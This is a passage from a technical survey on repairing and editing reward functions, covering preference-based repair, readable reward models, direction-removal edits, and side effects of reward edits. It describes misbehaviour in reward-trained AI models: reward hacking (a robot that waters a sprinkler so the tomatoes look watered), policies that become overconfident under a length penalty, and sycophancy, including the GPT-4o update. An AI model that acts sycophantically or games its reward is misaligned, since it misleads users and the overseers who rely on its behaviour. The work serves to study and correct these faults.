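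In the tests, a program simulated the user. It needed about three marks to stop a robot turning on the spot, about four to limit a shop's orders, and 123 to reduce lane changes on a motorway, where the fault takes many forms. A correct explanation therefore carries far more information than a single choice. But somebody still has to set the size of the penalty. Only the largest of three sizes worked on the motorway, while for the turning robot the largest of four was slower than the second largest. Gajcin and colleagues tried the sizes by hand and checked the results against the behaviour they wanted, which is the semi-blind tuning the method was meant to automate.

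### When repair beats relearning

Repair has the greatest advantage when the written reward is wrong about a few transitions and optimising it leads straight to them. Suppose the delivery robot can take four routes, and the reference policy is its usual driver, who always takes route 2.

| Route | Written reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 (reference) | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |
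| 4 | 3 | 2 |

The robot takes route 1, and the owner says route 2 is better. The correction lowers route 1 below 4, so the robot now takes route 3, the best one. One comparison is enough, even though the written reward is also off by 1 for each of the other three routes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that with $n$ routes arranged like this, comparing random pairs would take $n/2$ comparisons on average just to include the faulty route, or 50 comparisons for 100 routes.

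Now suppose that route 4 is worth 12 to the owner. The robot still ends on route 3. Neither the written reward nor the reference policy leads to route 4, so it never appears in a comparison. When the owner prefers route 3 to route 2, she confirms what the written reward already predicts, and the repair stops. Lowering rewards works well when the written reward leads the policy to a bad behaviour, but a good behaviour that the reward undervalues may go undiscovered.

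Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and who prefers the trajectory with less regret. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. A variant of PBRR can also compare other policies that might still be the best, which would include route 4. This variant has a stronger guarantee, but the calculation is impractical for tasks as complex as the benchmarks, so the main experiments did not include it.

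Repair also needs a written reward that contains some useful information. Comparisons can correct even a reversed sign. When Cao and colleagues reversed a written reward for pressing a button, their robot still learned to succeed every time. Their correction network receives the written reward's value as an input, so it can learn that low values mean good behaviour. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a random neural network in the tomato task, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance. They recommend learning from scratch in such cases.

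The most serious failure would occur when the judge can't see the fault. In the tomato task, the sprinkler makes the tomatoes look watered. The simulated judge knew they were dry, but a person watching through the robot's camera might prefer the trajectory that ends at the sprinkler. The written reward gives the same ranking, so the pair would go into $D^+$, and the objective would preserve the sprinkler reward that needs correcting. Further rounds would not help, because the person would make the same mistake each time.

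## Editing named parts of a language reward model

Someone who already knows that a reward model scores long answers too highly should not have to label thousands more comparisons to correct it. But to edit the model directly, they first have to find where the network represents length. Some researchers avoid this search by building reward models from parts that people can name. Others take a finished reward model, find a pattern in its internal activity that correlates with the unwanted attribute, and stop that pattern from affecting the score. Neither approach needs new preference labels once the reward model exists.

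### Reward models with readable parts

Bewley and Lécué (2022) fitted reward trees to preference comparisons for control tasks. A reward tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the current state that leads to a number. The delivery robot's tree might start with whether the robot has spilled anything and, if so, continue with whether it is in a hospital corridor. The reward would be 0 for no spill, −20 for a spill in the corridor and −5 for a spill anywhere else. A person could change any of the three numbers, or make a structural edit by adding a question. Bewley and Lécué used the trees' readable structure to look for faults in their learned rewards.

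Trees need measured inputs, such as position or speed, and a written response does not come with a list of these. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, train a network to supply them. It scores each response on ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. A second network sets the weight of each concept from the prompt:

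$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $c_k$ is the response's score on concept $k$, and $w_k(x)$ is that concept's weight for this prompt. Verbosity can therefore count heavily against a summary and hardly at all against a story. But there is no single verbosity weight to edit. To halve the penalty everywhere, someone would have to multiply the second network's output by 0.5, without knowing which prompts had large weights.

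GPT-4o supplied the concept labels by judging which response in a pair was better on each concept. Labelling ten concepts for every pair is expensive, so the algorithm of Laguna and colleagues requests the labels likely to reduce its uncertainty most. This raised accuracy on the concepts faster than requesting labels at random did, with about the same accuracy on preferences. Success was measured by these two accuracies, so the results don't show whether people could correct a mistake by changing the weights. One difficulty would be that concepts overlap. The ten include correctness, truthfulness and honesty, so someone who raised the weights on all three could reward much the same quality three times, as a participant in the food study could by scoring three measures of need.

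A sparse autoencoder finds features without being given a list of concepts. It is a network that rewrites a model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that represents the text so far, as a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, and tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model called SARM and makes the reward a weighted sum of the features. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one response. GPT-4o describes the features from the passages that activate them.

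A person edits SARM by multiplying a feature's weight by some number. Zhang and colleagues did this for the one feature most closely tied to safe answers, according to an automatic score. On a separate benchmark, SARM's scores rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly moved for anything else, including bad answers to the same questions. The rise is weak evidence that the feature is specific to safe answers, since a larger weight raises the score of any response that activates the feature. The stability of the other scores is better evidence.

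Making the reward readable did not reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, while the best conventional 8-billion-parameter model in the comparison scored 71.8.

The descriptions are less dependable. GPT-4o linked one positively weighted feature to communication, privacy and ethical considerations. The feature's example passages include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. Someone who doubled this weight to make a model more ethical might also teach it to end every answer with an offer of further help.

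A rubric states the reward in words, so nobody has to interpret features. It lists criteria with points for each, such as 5 points for giving the correct dose of a medicine, and a language model judges which criteria a response meets. People edit it by changing a sentence or a number. The written rules in the food study give some idea of how well people would do this. Whoever writes the rubric still has to decide how many points a correct dose is worth compared with a clear explanation. The language model may also apply an edited sentence differently than its writer intended.

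### Finding a direction from pairs of examples

Most reward models have no named parts, but their last step is usually simple. The network turns the prompt and response into a hidden state $h$. A final layer, the reward head, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

This is a linear reward whose features have no names. If an attribute such as length corresponds to a consistent direction in the hidden state, an algorithm can find that direction and remove it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do this in three steps:

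1. They collect pairs of responses that differ in the unwanted attribute and as little else as possible. For hedging, one response begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other simply states the answer.
2. They average the hidden states of the responses with the attribute, subtract the average for the responses without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $p$.
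3. When the reward model scores a new response, they subtract the part of its hidden state that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1, which removes the whole component. With a linear reward head, this is equivalent to changing the weights to $w' = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p$. The method therefore edits the learned reward function directly, without anyone having to inspect the weights.

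Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, one for emojis and one for length, and the reward head gave them weights of 2 and 1. Pairs that differ only in emojis give the direction (1, 0), and the edit changes the weights to (0, 1). The reward then ignores emojis and treats length as before. In a real reward model, the hidden state has thousands of numbers and an attribute can be spread over many of them, so a person could not find the right change by hand.

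### Biases that one direction can remove

Fein and colleagues chose the biases themselves and tested the method on five reward models, four recent ones and the older DeBERTa. For length, they had a small language model solve school maths problems many times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A good reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long.

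DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had their ordinary lengths, but it usually preferred the correct solution when that solution was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, but retraining on it overcorrected, and the models penalised long correct solutions. They sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

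Removing the length direction significantly reduced the gap in both cases without lowering accuracy on the short solutions. The same procedure can repair opposite faults because it sets the reward's dependence on the direction to zero, whether that dependence was positive or negative. A person adding a length penalty by hand would first have to know which fault the model had, because a penalty that helped DeBERTa would make the newer models worse.

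The effect carried over to the more varied text in RewardBench 2, where the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the newer models, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected if the model had been penalising length too much.

Hedging gave a similar result. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a hedged version of the same answer. Adding doubt to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. After the edit, each model preferred direct answers on the questions it could answer and hedged ones on the questions it got wrong. The pairs that defined the direction did not indicate which questions the model could answer, so this pattern was presumably already there, hidden by a general preference for directness.

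Full removal is not always best. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and checked which label each reward model preferred. A well-calibrated model should prefer high confidence on questions where it ranks the correct answer first. The table shows the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness for three of the models at different strengths of removal.

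| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the other two models. Their preference for confident labels contained useful information, and the edit removed that information along with the bias. Finding the best edit strength for each model required knowing which answers were correct.

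The reward models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and their accuracy varied by 2 to 28 per cent between positions. Removing a direction for position significantly reduced this variation in three of the five models.

Fein and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 to check for general damage. It averaged 70.1 per cent before the edits and 69.3 per cent after all of them together, a loss of 0.8 points. That small loss is more reassuring than their statistical test, which ruled out only a loss of 5 points or more, a lenient standard given that about 5 points separate the top five models there.

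The researchers also used the edited rewards to pick the best of 64 responses, which is closer to how developers use reward models. On 512 general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five models, the chosen responses also did better in a comparison that adjusts for length. For this test, however, they built a new length direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from maths problems. On maths problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

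### Biases that resist

The same method did not correct sycophancy, here meaning a preference for responses that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggested answer to the user's message. The models preferred to agree with the suggestion 24 to 63 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and 60 to almost 100 per cent of the time when it was right. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

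They conclude that agreement shares a direction with signals that the reward model needs. If correct and incorrect answers also differ along $p$, removing $p$ erases part of that difference. This is plausible because users are often right, and a good answer then agrees with them. The person making the correction objects to agreement only when the user is wrong, and a single direction may not capture that condition. The delivery robot's owner had a similar problem when she could not express her rule about hospitals with one weight on spills.

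Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model style as a resistant bias. They measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and compared this with its reward. Across 4,800 responses, the absolute correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some individual language models. A reward model may therefore score a response higher because it sounds like a familiar model. The evidence is a measurement rather than a failed attempt to remove the bias. They argue that removing one direction would not be enough because style has many sources, which vary with the prompt and are mixed up with content.

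### Setting the strength with validation data

In *BIASREDUCER* (September 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues automate more of the work. They prepare edits for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. An algorithm then chooses which edits to apply to each new set of responses.

It first trains a kind of sparse autoencoder in which one feature stands for each attribute. Two sources of information give the length feature its meaning. One is the difference in word count between the responses in existing preference pairs, and the other is a set of rewrites that lengthen or shorten a response. The algorithm then computes the covariance between the length feature and every number in the hidden state. This gives a direction $C_a$ for the attribute, and the edit to the reward head is

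$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

This is the same edit that Fein and colleagues use, but with a different direction, and $\lambda$ is its strength. The edit multiplies the reward's dependence on that direction by $1 - \lambda$. A strength of 0.5 halves the dependence, 1 removes it, and 1.5 reverses its sign and halves its size.

To choose the strength, the algorithm tries 12 values from 0.125 to 2. For each, it measures how much the scores change and how much accuracy falls on 13,172 existing preference pairs that it did not use to find the direction. It keeps the value that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. For example, if larger strengths change the scores more, and strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 lower accuracy by 0.3, 1.2 and 3 points, the algorithm chooses 1.

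This rule picks the strongest edit that doesn't lower the reward model's accuracy on the validation pairs too much, which may not be the strength needed to correct the bias. If a strong edit barely lowers accuracy, the rule can reverse the preference instead of just removing it. That happened with one of the reward models, whose length edit had a strength of 1.5. The accuracy limit can also make a useful edit too weak. When Liu and colleagues fixed the strength at 1 and applied a single edit, the average gain on one of their three benchmarks was 7.7 points, compared with 6.2 for the strengths chosen by validation. The strengths chosen by validation did better on the other two benchmarks.

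For a new set of responses, the algorithm ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on each and how much each edit would change the scores. It doesn't require data on which responses people prefer. For the same reward model, it ranked sycophancy first on one benchmark and length first on another. The full version combines up to four edits and limits the total loss of accuracy to the same 2 points.

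Liu and colleagues tested it on five reward models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and includes, for comparison, the better of two methods that trained the reward models further.

| Benchmark | Original | Further training | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

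The combined edits gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, and further training with RRM gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6. RRM normally builds a reward model from a base language model, but here it only adjusted finished reward models, so these results do not show that editing beats retraining in general. Even when used this way, RRM did better than the edits on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five reward models. A second training method gained 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points. It used pairs rewritten to vary the same attributes, so it is a closer test of whether editing uses that information better.

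The benchmarks also give high scores to methods that overcorrect. In every Arena-StyleConflict pair, people had preferred the shorter response, and the longer one had at least as much formatting, so a reward function that always chose the shorter response would score 100 per cent. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better response always has the plainer style. A large gain on either benchmark could therefore come from removing a preference for length and formatting or from reversing it. The limit on lost accuracy makes a complete reversal unlikely, but results on these two benchmarks cannot rule out a partial one.

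Training a policy on the edited reward is a better test. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models on one of the reward models before and after editing, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge their responses to 100 new prompts. With the edited reward, the share of responses judged unnecessarily wordy fell from 74 to 58 per cent for one policy and from 70 to 55 per cent for the other. Quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 for the first policy and barely changed for the second. These measures would not reveal every side effect, and Lamparth and colleagues had found that a penalty on length could make a policy overconfident.

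Sycophantic responses also fell, from 8 to 4 per cent for one policy and from 11 to 3 per cent for the other. This may not contradict the finding that sycophancy is hard to correct with a linear edit, because the two studies measured different things. The judge counted only unwarranted agreement, so its figures don't show whether the policies also agreed less with users who were right. The counts are also small, since 4 per cent of 100 prompts is four responses. When Liu and colleagues applied the sycophancy edit alone, it raised one reward model's accuracy by 3 to 12 points on the three benchmarks and lowered another's by about 1 point on each.

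### A readable feature is not always the right thing to change

A sparse autoencoder lets a person read the description of a feature and turn that feature down. In SARM, this is bound to affect the reward, which depends only on the features. An ordinary reward head responds to the whole hidden state, so the same attribute may also affect the reward by other routes. Liu and colleagues tried editing along the vector their autoencoder uses to represent each attribute in the hidden state. Knowing which feature stands for length was not enough to find the right edit. The average gain on the three benchmarks was 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with 6 to 16 points for the covariance direction.

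*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gets better results from individual features by switching them off earlier in the network. It targets Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 responses with Markdown and a plain version of each. An algorithm then identified features that were consistently more active on the formatted versions, and set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

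Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on pairs where the wrong answer had better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points on pairs where the right answer had better formatting, because formatting no longer helped identify the right answer. It fell by 1 point where both answers had the same formatting. Testing all three kinds of pairs can detect a reversed preference, which a benchmark with only the first kind cannot.

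Sun and colleagues tried a simpler edit that did not use features. They averaged the difference between formatted and plain hidden states at several layers and subtracted that vector from every response. One reward model's accuracy rose from 47 to 82 per cent on the hard pairs but fell from 89 to 21 per cent on the easy ones, because it now scored plain text higher almost regardless of content. Sun and colleagues conclude that this kind of correction requires sparse features, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. Fein and colleagues also used average differences, and their edits did little damage. They worked only at the final layer and removed only as much of the average-difference direction as each response contained. Subtracting a fixed vector at that layer would lower every score equally and leave the rankings unchanged. Subtracting it earlier changes the input to all the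 later layers, with effects that are hard to predict.

An edit made for one reward model can also harm another. Editing the ten features found in one model raised a second model's accuracy on hard pairs by 28 points but lowered it on easy pairs from 92 to 54 per cent. Both models came from the same base language model and represented formatting in similar ways, but they relied on formatting differently. Reusing the list of features without testing it would have made the second model worse overall.

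### Naming the attribute and supplying the examples

These methods divide the work between a person and an algorithm, much as the robot studies with feature questions did. The person says that emojis or hedging should not affect the score and provides examples with and without them. The algorithm finds the direction and, in some methods, the strength.

So far, however, researchers have named the attributes, and language models or templates have produced most of the examples. Someone without a researcher's training might supply pairs that differ in more than the intended attribute. In the example with two numbers, suppose every response with emojis is also longer by the same amount. The direction then points equally towards emojis and length, and full removal changes the weights from (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5). Because the algorithm removes exactly the direction the pairs specify, the model still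 rewards emojis, at a quarter of the old rate, and now penalises length, which nobody wanted to change.

The pairs are easier to check than the weights because people can read them. Sun and colleagues used a program to confirm that only one version in each pair contained Markdown, then read 50 pairs to check that the content matched. Such checks work for formatting, which can change while the words stay the same. It is harder to write two answers that differ only in sycophancy.

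The automatic descriptions of features need checking as well. SteerRM finds a feature that responds to the pair of asterisks that marks bold text in Markdown, but GPT-4o-mini described it as responding to passages that highlight the key features of things. Someone who relied on that description might leave the feature alone, or switch it off to make answers less promotional.

Full removal also assumes that the right weight for the attribute is zero. That makes sense for emojis in a test of correctness, but many faults are a matter of degree. The delivery robot's owner wants a spill penalty of 5 instead of 2. If she supplied pairs of routes with and without spills, full removal would eliminate the penalty. The same formula could raise the penalty to 5 with a strength of −1.5, which multiplies it by 2.5. But she would have to choose −1.5, which requires the same judgment of size that people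 find hard when they edit a weight directly. Validation data can show how much a given strength reduces accuracy on other people's choices, but not how much a spill matters to her.

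## Side effects of changing one term in a reward

An edit can achieve its intended change and still make a system worse, because training on the edited reward can change traits that nobody edited. The clearest experimental case is the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested. They call the result reward bias substitution, in which the edit reduces one bias and the trained policy relies more on another.

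### A penalty on length

The researchers chose the penalty themselves and subtracted it from a reward model's score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2, and $n(y)$ is the length of the response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The strength $\lambda$ is the number of points subtracted for every 100 tokens. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained on this reward four times at each of three settings of $\lambda$: 0, 4 and 8. The runs at 0 had no penalty and served as the control.

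| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The last row gives the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that its confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, so someone who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the edit successful.

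In the control runs, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been in the original model, so the penalty did the damage.

It is less clear how the penalty lowered accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the model became overconfident mostly by getting more answers wrong. Shorter responses could have lowered accuracy directly by leaving out steps that had helped the model reach the answer. A multiple-choice question needs only a letter, which would explain why accuracy on MMLU held up. Confidence rose and accuracy fell together under the penalty, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

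This correction may also have been unnecessary, because the reward model's developers had already curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens may have been far larger than any remaining bias. The experiment is therefore a realistic example of what happens when someone picks a penalty by intuition, but weak evidence about the effects of a carefully measured edit.

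### How one weight restrains another

Part of the explanation is that hedging adds words, and at the strongest setting a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points. Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour direct answers over hedged ones, so the penalty strengthened an existing incentive to drop the hedge.

The more general explanation requires a little algebra. Training usually charges the policy for straying from the model it started as, and the policy changes only as far as the reward pays for. Lamparth and colleagues work out a simplified case in which the reward is linear and the features of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution. After training, the average of feature $j$ is

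$$m_j = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \rho_{jk}\,w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the reward's weight on feature $k$, $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between the two features among the starting model's responses, and $\beta$ is the price of straying. The averages are in standard deviations above or below the starting model's own.

Suppose a reward gives length and confidence a weight of 1 each, and $\beta$ is 1. Longer responses tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. An engineer then removes the weight on length.

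| Feature | Weight before | Weight after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Confidence | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing the length term doubles average confidence, although the weight on confidence doesn't change. The reward for length had limited confidence because the starting model's long responses were also its hesitant ones, and moving towards them made the policy somewhat more hesitant. Without the length term, nothing counteracts the reward for confidence. Length also falls below the starting model's average, even though the reward no longer depends on it, because the most confident responses happen to be short.

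Removing the length term from a reward can also lower accuracy. If longer responses tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.3, average accuracy falls by 0.3 standard deviations when the term is removed.

Someone who tested the edited reward on a stored set of responses would not see these side effects. They would find that the weight on length had gone from 1 to 0 and the weight on confidence had stayed at 1, as the engineer intended.

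### Five outcomes with the same test scores

Lamparth and colleagues classify an edit by comparing the policy trained on the old reward with the policy trained on the new one. They check whether the true reward rose or fell, and whether any other unwanted trait changed. The table adapts the numbers from their proof to the example above. The learned reward gives length, confidence and accuracy a weight of 1 each, the true reward is accuracy alone, and the edit removes length.

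| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An edit also counts as substitution if another unwanted trait changes and accuracy stays the same.

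Only the starting model differs from row to row. The reward function, the edit and the test set are the same, so every metric computed from the test set is the same too. These metrics include how often the edited reward picks the better response, how strongly its scores correlate with length, and even how closely they would match the true reward if it were known. They therefore can't be used to distinguish a successful edit from a harmful one. Adding more test responses, or a section on sycophancy, doesn't help unless the responses come from the newly trained policy.

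The classification treats any change in another unwanted trait, even a decrease, as contamination or substitution. If length and confidence were positively correlated in the starting model, removing the length term would make the policy less confident as well as briefer. Most people would welcome lower confidence in an overconfident model, but the change would still rule out the label "success".

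Overcorrection can happen for two reasons that call for different responses. The edit may be too strong, such as a spill penalty of 500 when a delivery robot's owner wants 5. Or the feature may have carried useful information, so removing any of it does harm. To find out which, Lamparth and colleagues recommend training policies on rewards with weaker versions of the edit. If one of these policies beats the policy trained on the unedited reward, the problem was only the strength of the original edit.

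The test set can also change the outcome if an algorithm uses it to work out the edit. Suppose a reward falls with length among very short responses and rises with length among all others. Given mostly very short responses, the algorithm would estimate that the reward falls with length and add a length bonus, whereas ordinary responses would lead it to add a length penalty. In a simulated case of this kind, changing only the average of the test data turned a contaminated success into a harmful substitution. In practice, an edit fitted to people's judgments could have a different effect from one fitted to a language model's judgments of the same responses.

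An edit can do harm without changing the ranking of any two responses. Doubling every score preserves all rankings but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$, so in the simplified case the policy moves twice as far from its starting point. Removing one term usually changes the spread of the scores, and a test that counts only correct rankings can't detect this.

### Measuring the trained policy

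To check for side effects in the new policy's behavior, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the reward before and after the edit, either in a short training run or by using it to pick the best of several responses. They would measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as correctness. They would also repeat the test with two or more starting models from different families, since the starting model alone can determine the outcome, and report how much the spread of the scores changed.

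A short proof shows that these measurements are enough to classify an edit correctly, because the classification is defined by the same quantities. In practice, the difficulty is measuring the true reward, which nobody can write down for most tasks. Factual accuracy covers only some of what people want from a response. Evaluators also have to list the traits in advance, so a clean result means only that no listed trait changed. An unlisted trait could still have changed.

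Correlations in existing responses can suggest what to put on the list. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the writer at fault in every post. Responses that sided with the writer anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the post. A penalty on length might therefore encourage sycophancy.

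In the training experiment, though, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model gave in to users. The experiment may have tested a different kind of agreement from the Reddit posts, which ask for a moral judgment about the user. Training is needed to check whether a side effect suggested by a correlation actually occurs.

### Published corrections under the same test

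To see whether established methods have this problem, Lamparth and colleagues retested two published corrections for length on five reward models. One, developed by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the hidden state. (Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they were partly testing their own work.) The other, a calibration method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, fits a smooth curve to the scores and lengths of many responses and subtracts the curve from the scores. After each correction, the reward model picked the best of several responses to each prompt.

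The calibration worked very well when measured across all prompts together. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length preference, whether that had been for shorter or longer responses. On maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer responses after the correction, and the correlation was larger than before in the four newer ones.

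A small example shows how a correction can succeed across prompts and fail within them. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to two responses to a simple prompt, which are 100 and 200 words long, and 2 to two responses to a complex prompt, which are 300 and 400 words long. It has no preference about length when it compares responses to the same prompt. But across all four responses, scores rise with length, and the best straight line rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line gives:

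| Response | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, 100 words | 0 | −0.8 |
| Simple prompt, 200 words | 0 | −1.6 |
| Complex prompt, 300 words | 2 | −0.4 |
| Complex prompt, 400 words | 2 | −1.2 |

The correction brings the overall correlation to exactly zero, but it also creates a bias toward shorter responses, which now score 0.8 points higher on both prompts. A policy chooses only among responses to the same prompt, so this new bias is the one that would affect its behaviour.

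The effects on quality were mixed. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval fell in two of the tests and rose in two others, and accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points in one test. Two of the declines were too large for sampling noise to explain. Nobody measured the other traits in those two cases, so either overcorrection or substitution could be the cause. Fein and colleagues' method still improved results for four of the five reward models. The declines are a reason to test a correction on the specific reward model being corrected, but they don't show that either method is generally harmful.

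Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, including the two they had retested. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, counting the retest results. Another 12 measured the resulting policy and reported an improvement, but not what happened to a stated list of other traits. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward. None of the 30 reported enough to rule out substitution, and none measured the resulting policy's confidence, which a length correction is likely to affect.

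This count is only weak evidence of how often corrections go wrong. A method can succeed even if its authors didn't collect the evidence needed to meet this standard, and nearly all of the works predate the standard. The 12 papers that found the policy improved are still good evidence that those corrections helped on balance.

### How far the result reaches

The training experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one collection of prompts. A larger model may be able to answer a trivia question correctly without working it out at length, so it might lose less accuracy from a length penalty. It might also be better at finding other ways to increase its reward. The experiment doesn't show which of these effects would occur. Four runs at each penalty strength are enough to establish a 15-point drop in accuracy, but not much about smaller effects.

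The theorem holds for models of any size. It shows that starting models exist for which the same edit, with the same test scores, leads to opposite results, but it doesn't establish how common such models are. Test scores could still be a fair guide in most cases, without guaranteeing the result in any particular one. Lamparth and colleagues cite some evidence that the scores are a poor guide even in practice. In a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, for example, the reward model with the highest score on the benchmark RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

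The proof uses linear rewards and normally distributed features to keep the algebra simple, but the argument doesn't depend on real reward models having these properties. The argument requires the test responses to come from a source other than the starting model. If the starting model wrote them and $\beta$ is known, a researcher can estimate the outcome without any training by giving more weight to the responses that the edited reward favours. This estimate works badly when the trained policy would mostly write responses that the starting model rarely produces, which is also when the side effects are likely to be largest.

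The method also compares only averages. If a correction made a model overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history, its average confidence might not change, and the edit would pass.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was trained with a changed reward, which had side effects. GPT-4o was then the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model had become sycophantic. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

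OpenAI published two accounts within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which made the model supportive in a disingenuous way. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data.

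OpenAI's staff made a structural edit by adding a term to the reward, but the term's content came from users' preferences, so the change mixed the two ways of correcting a reward. The staff decided that user ratings should count but didn't specify what the ratings should favour, and users judged single responses without knowing how much a thumbs-up would count or what it would displace. This combination could produce a sycophantic model even if nobody in either group wanted one.

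OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, so the new signal probably added to the shift. The length term in the two-feature example similarly restrained confidence, but the engineer removed that term, whereas OpenAI diluted its restraining term by adding others.

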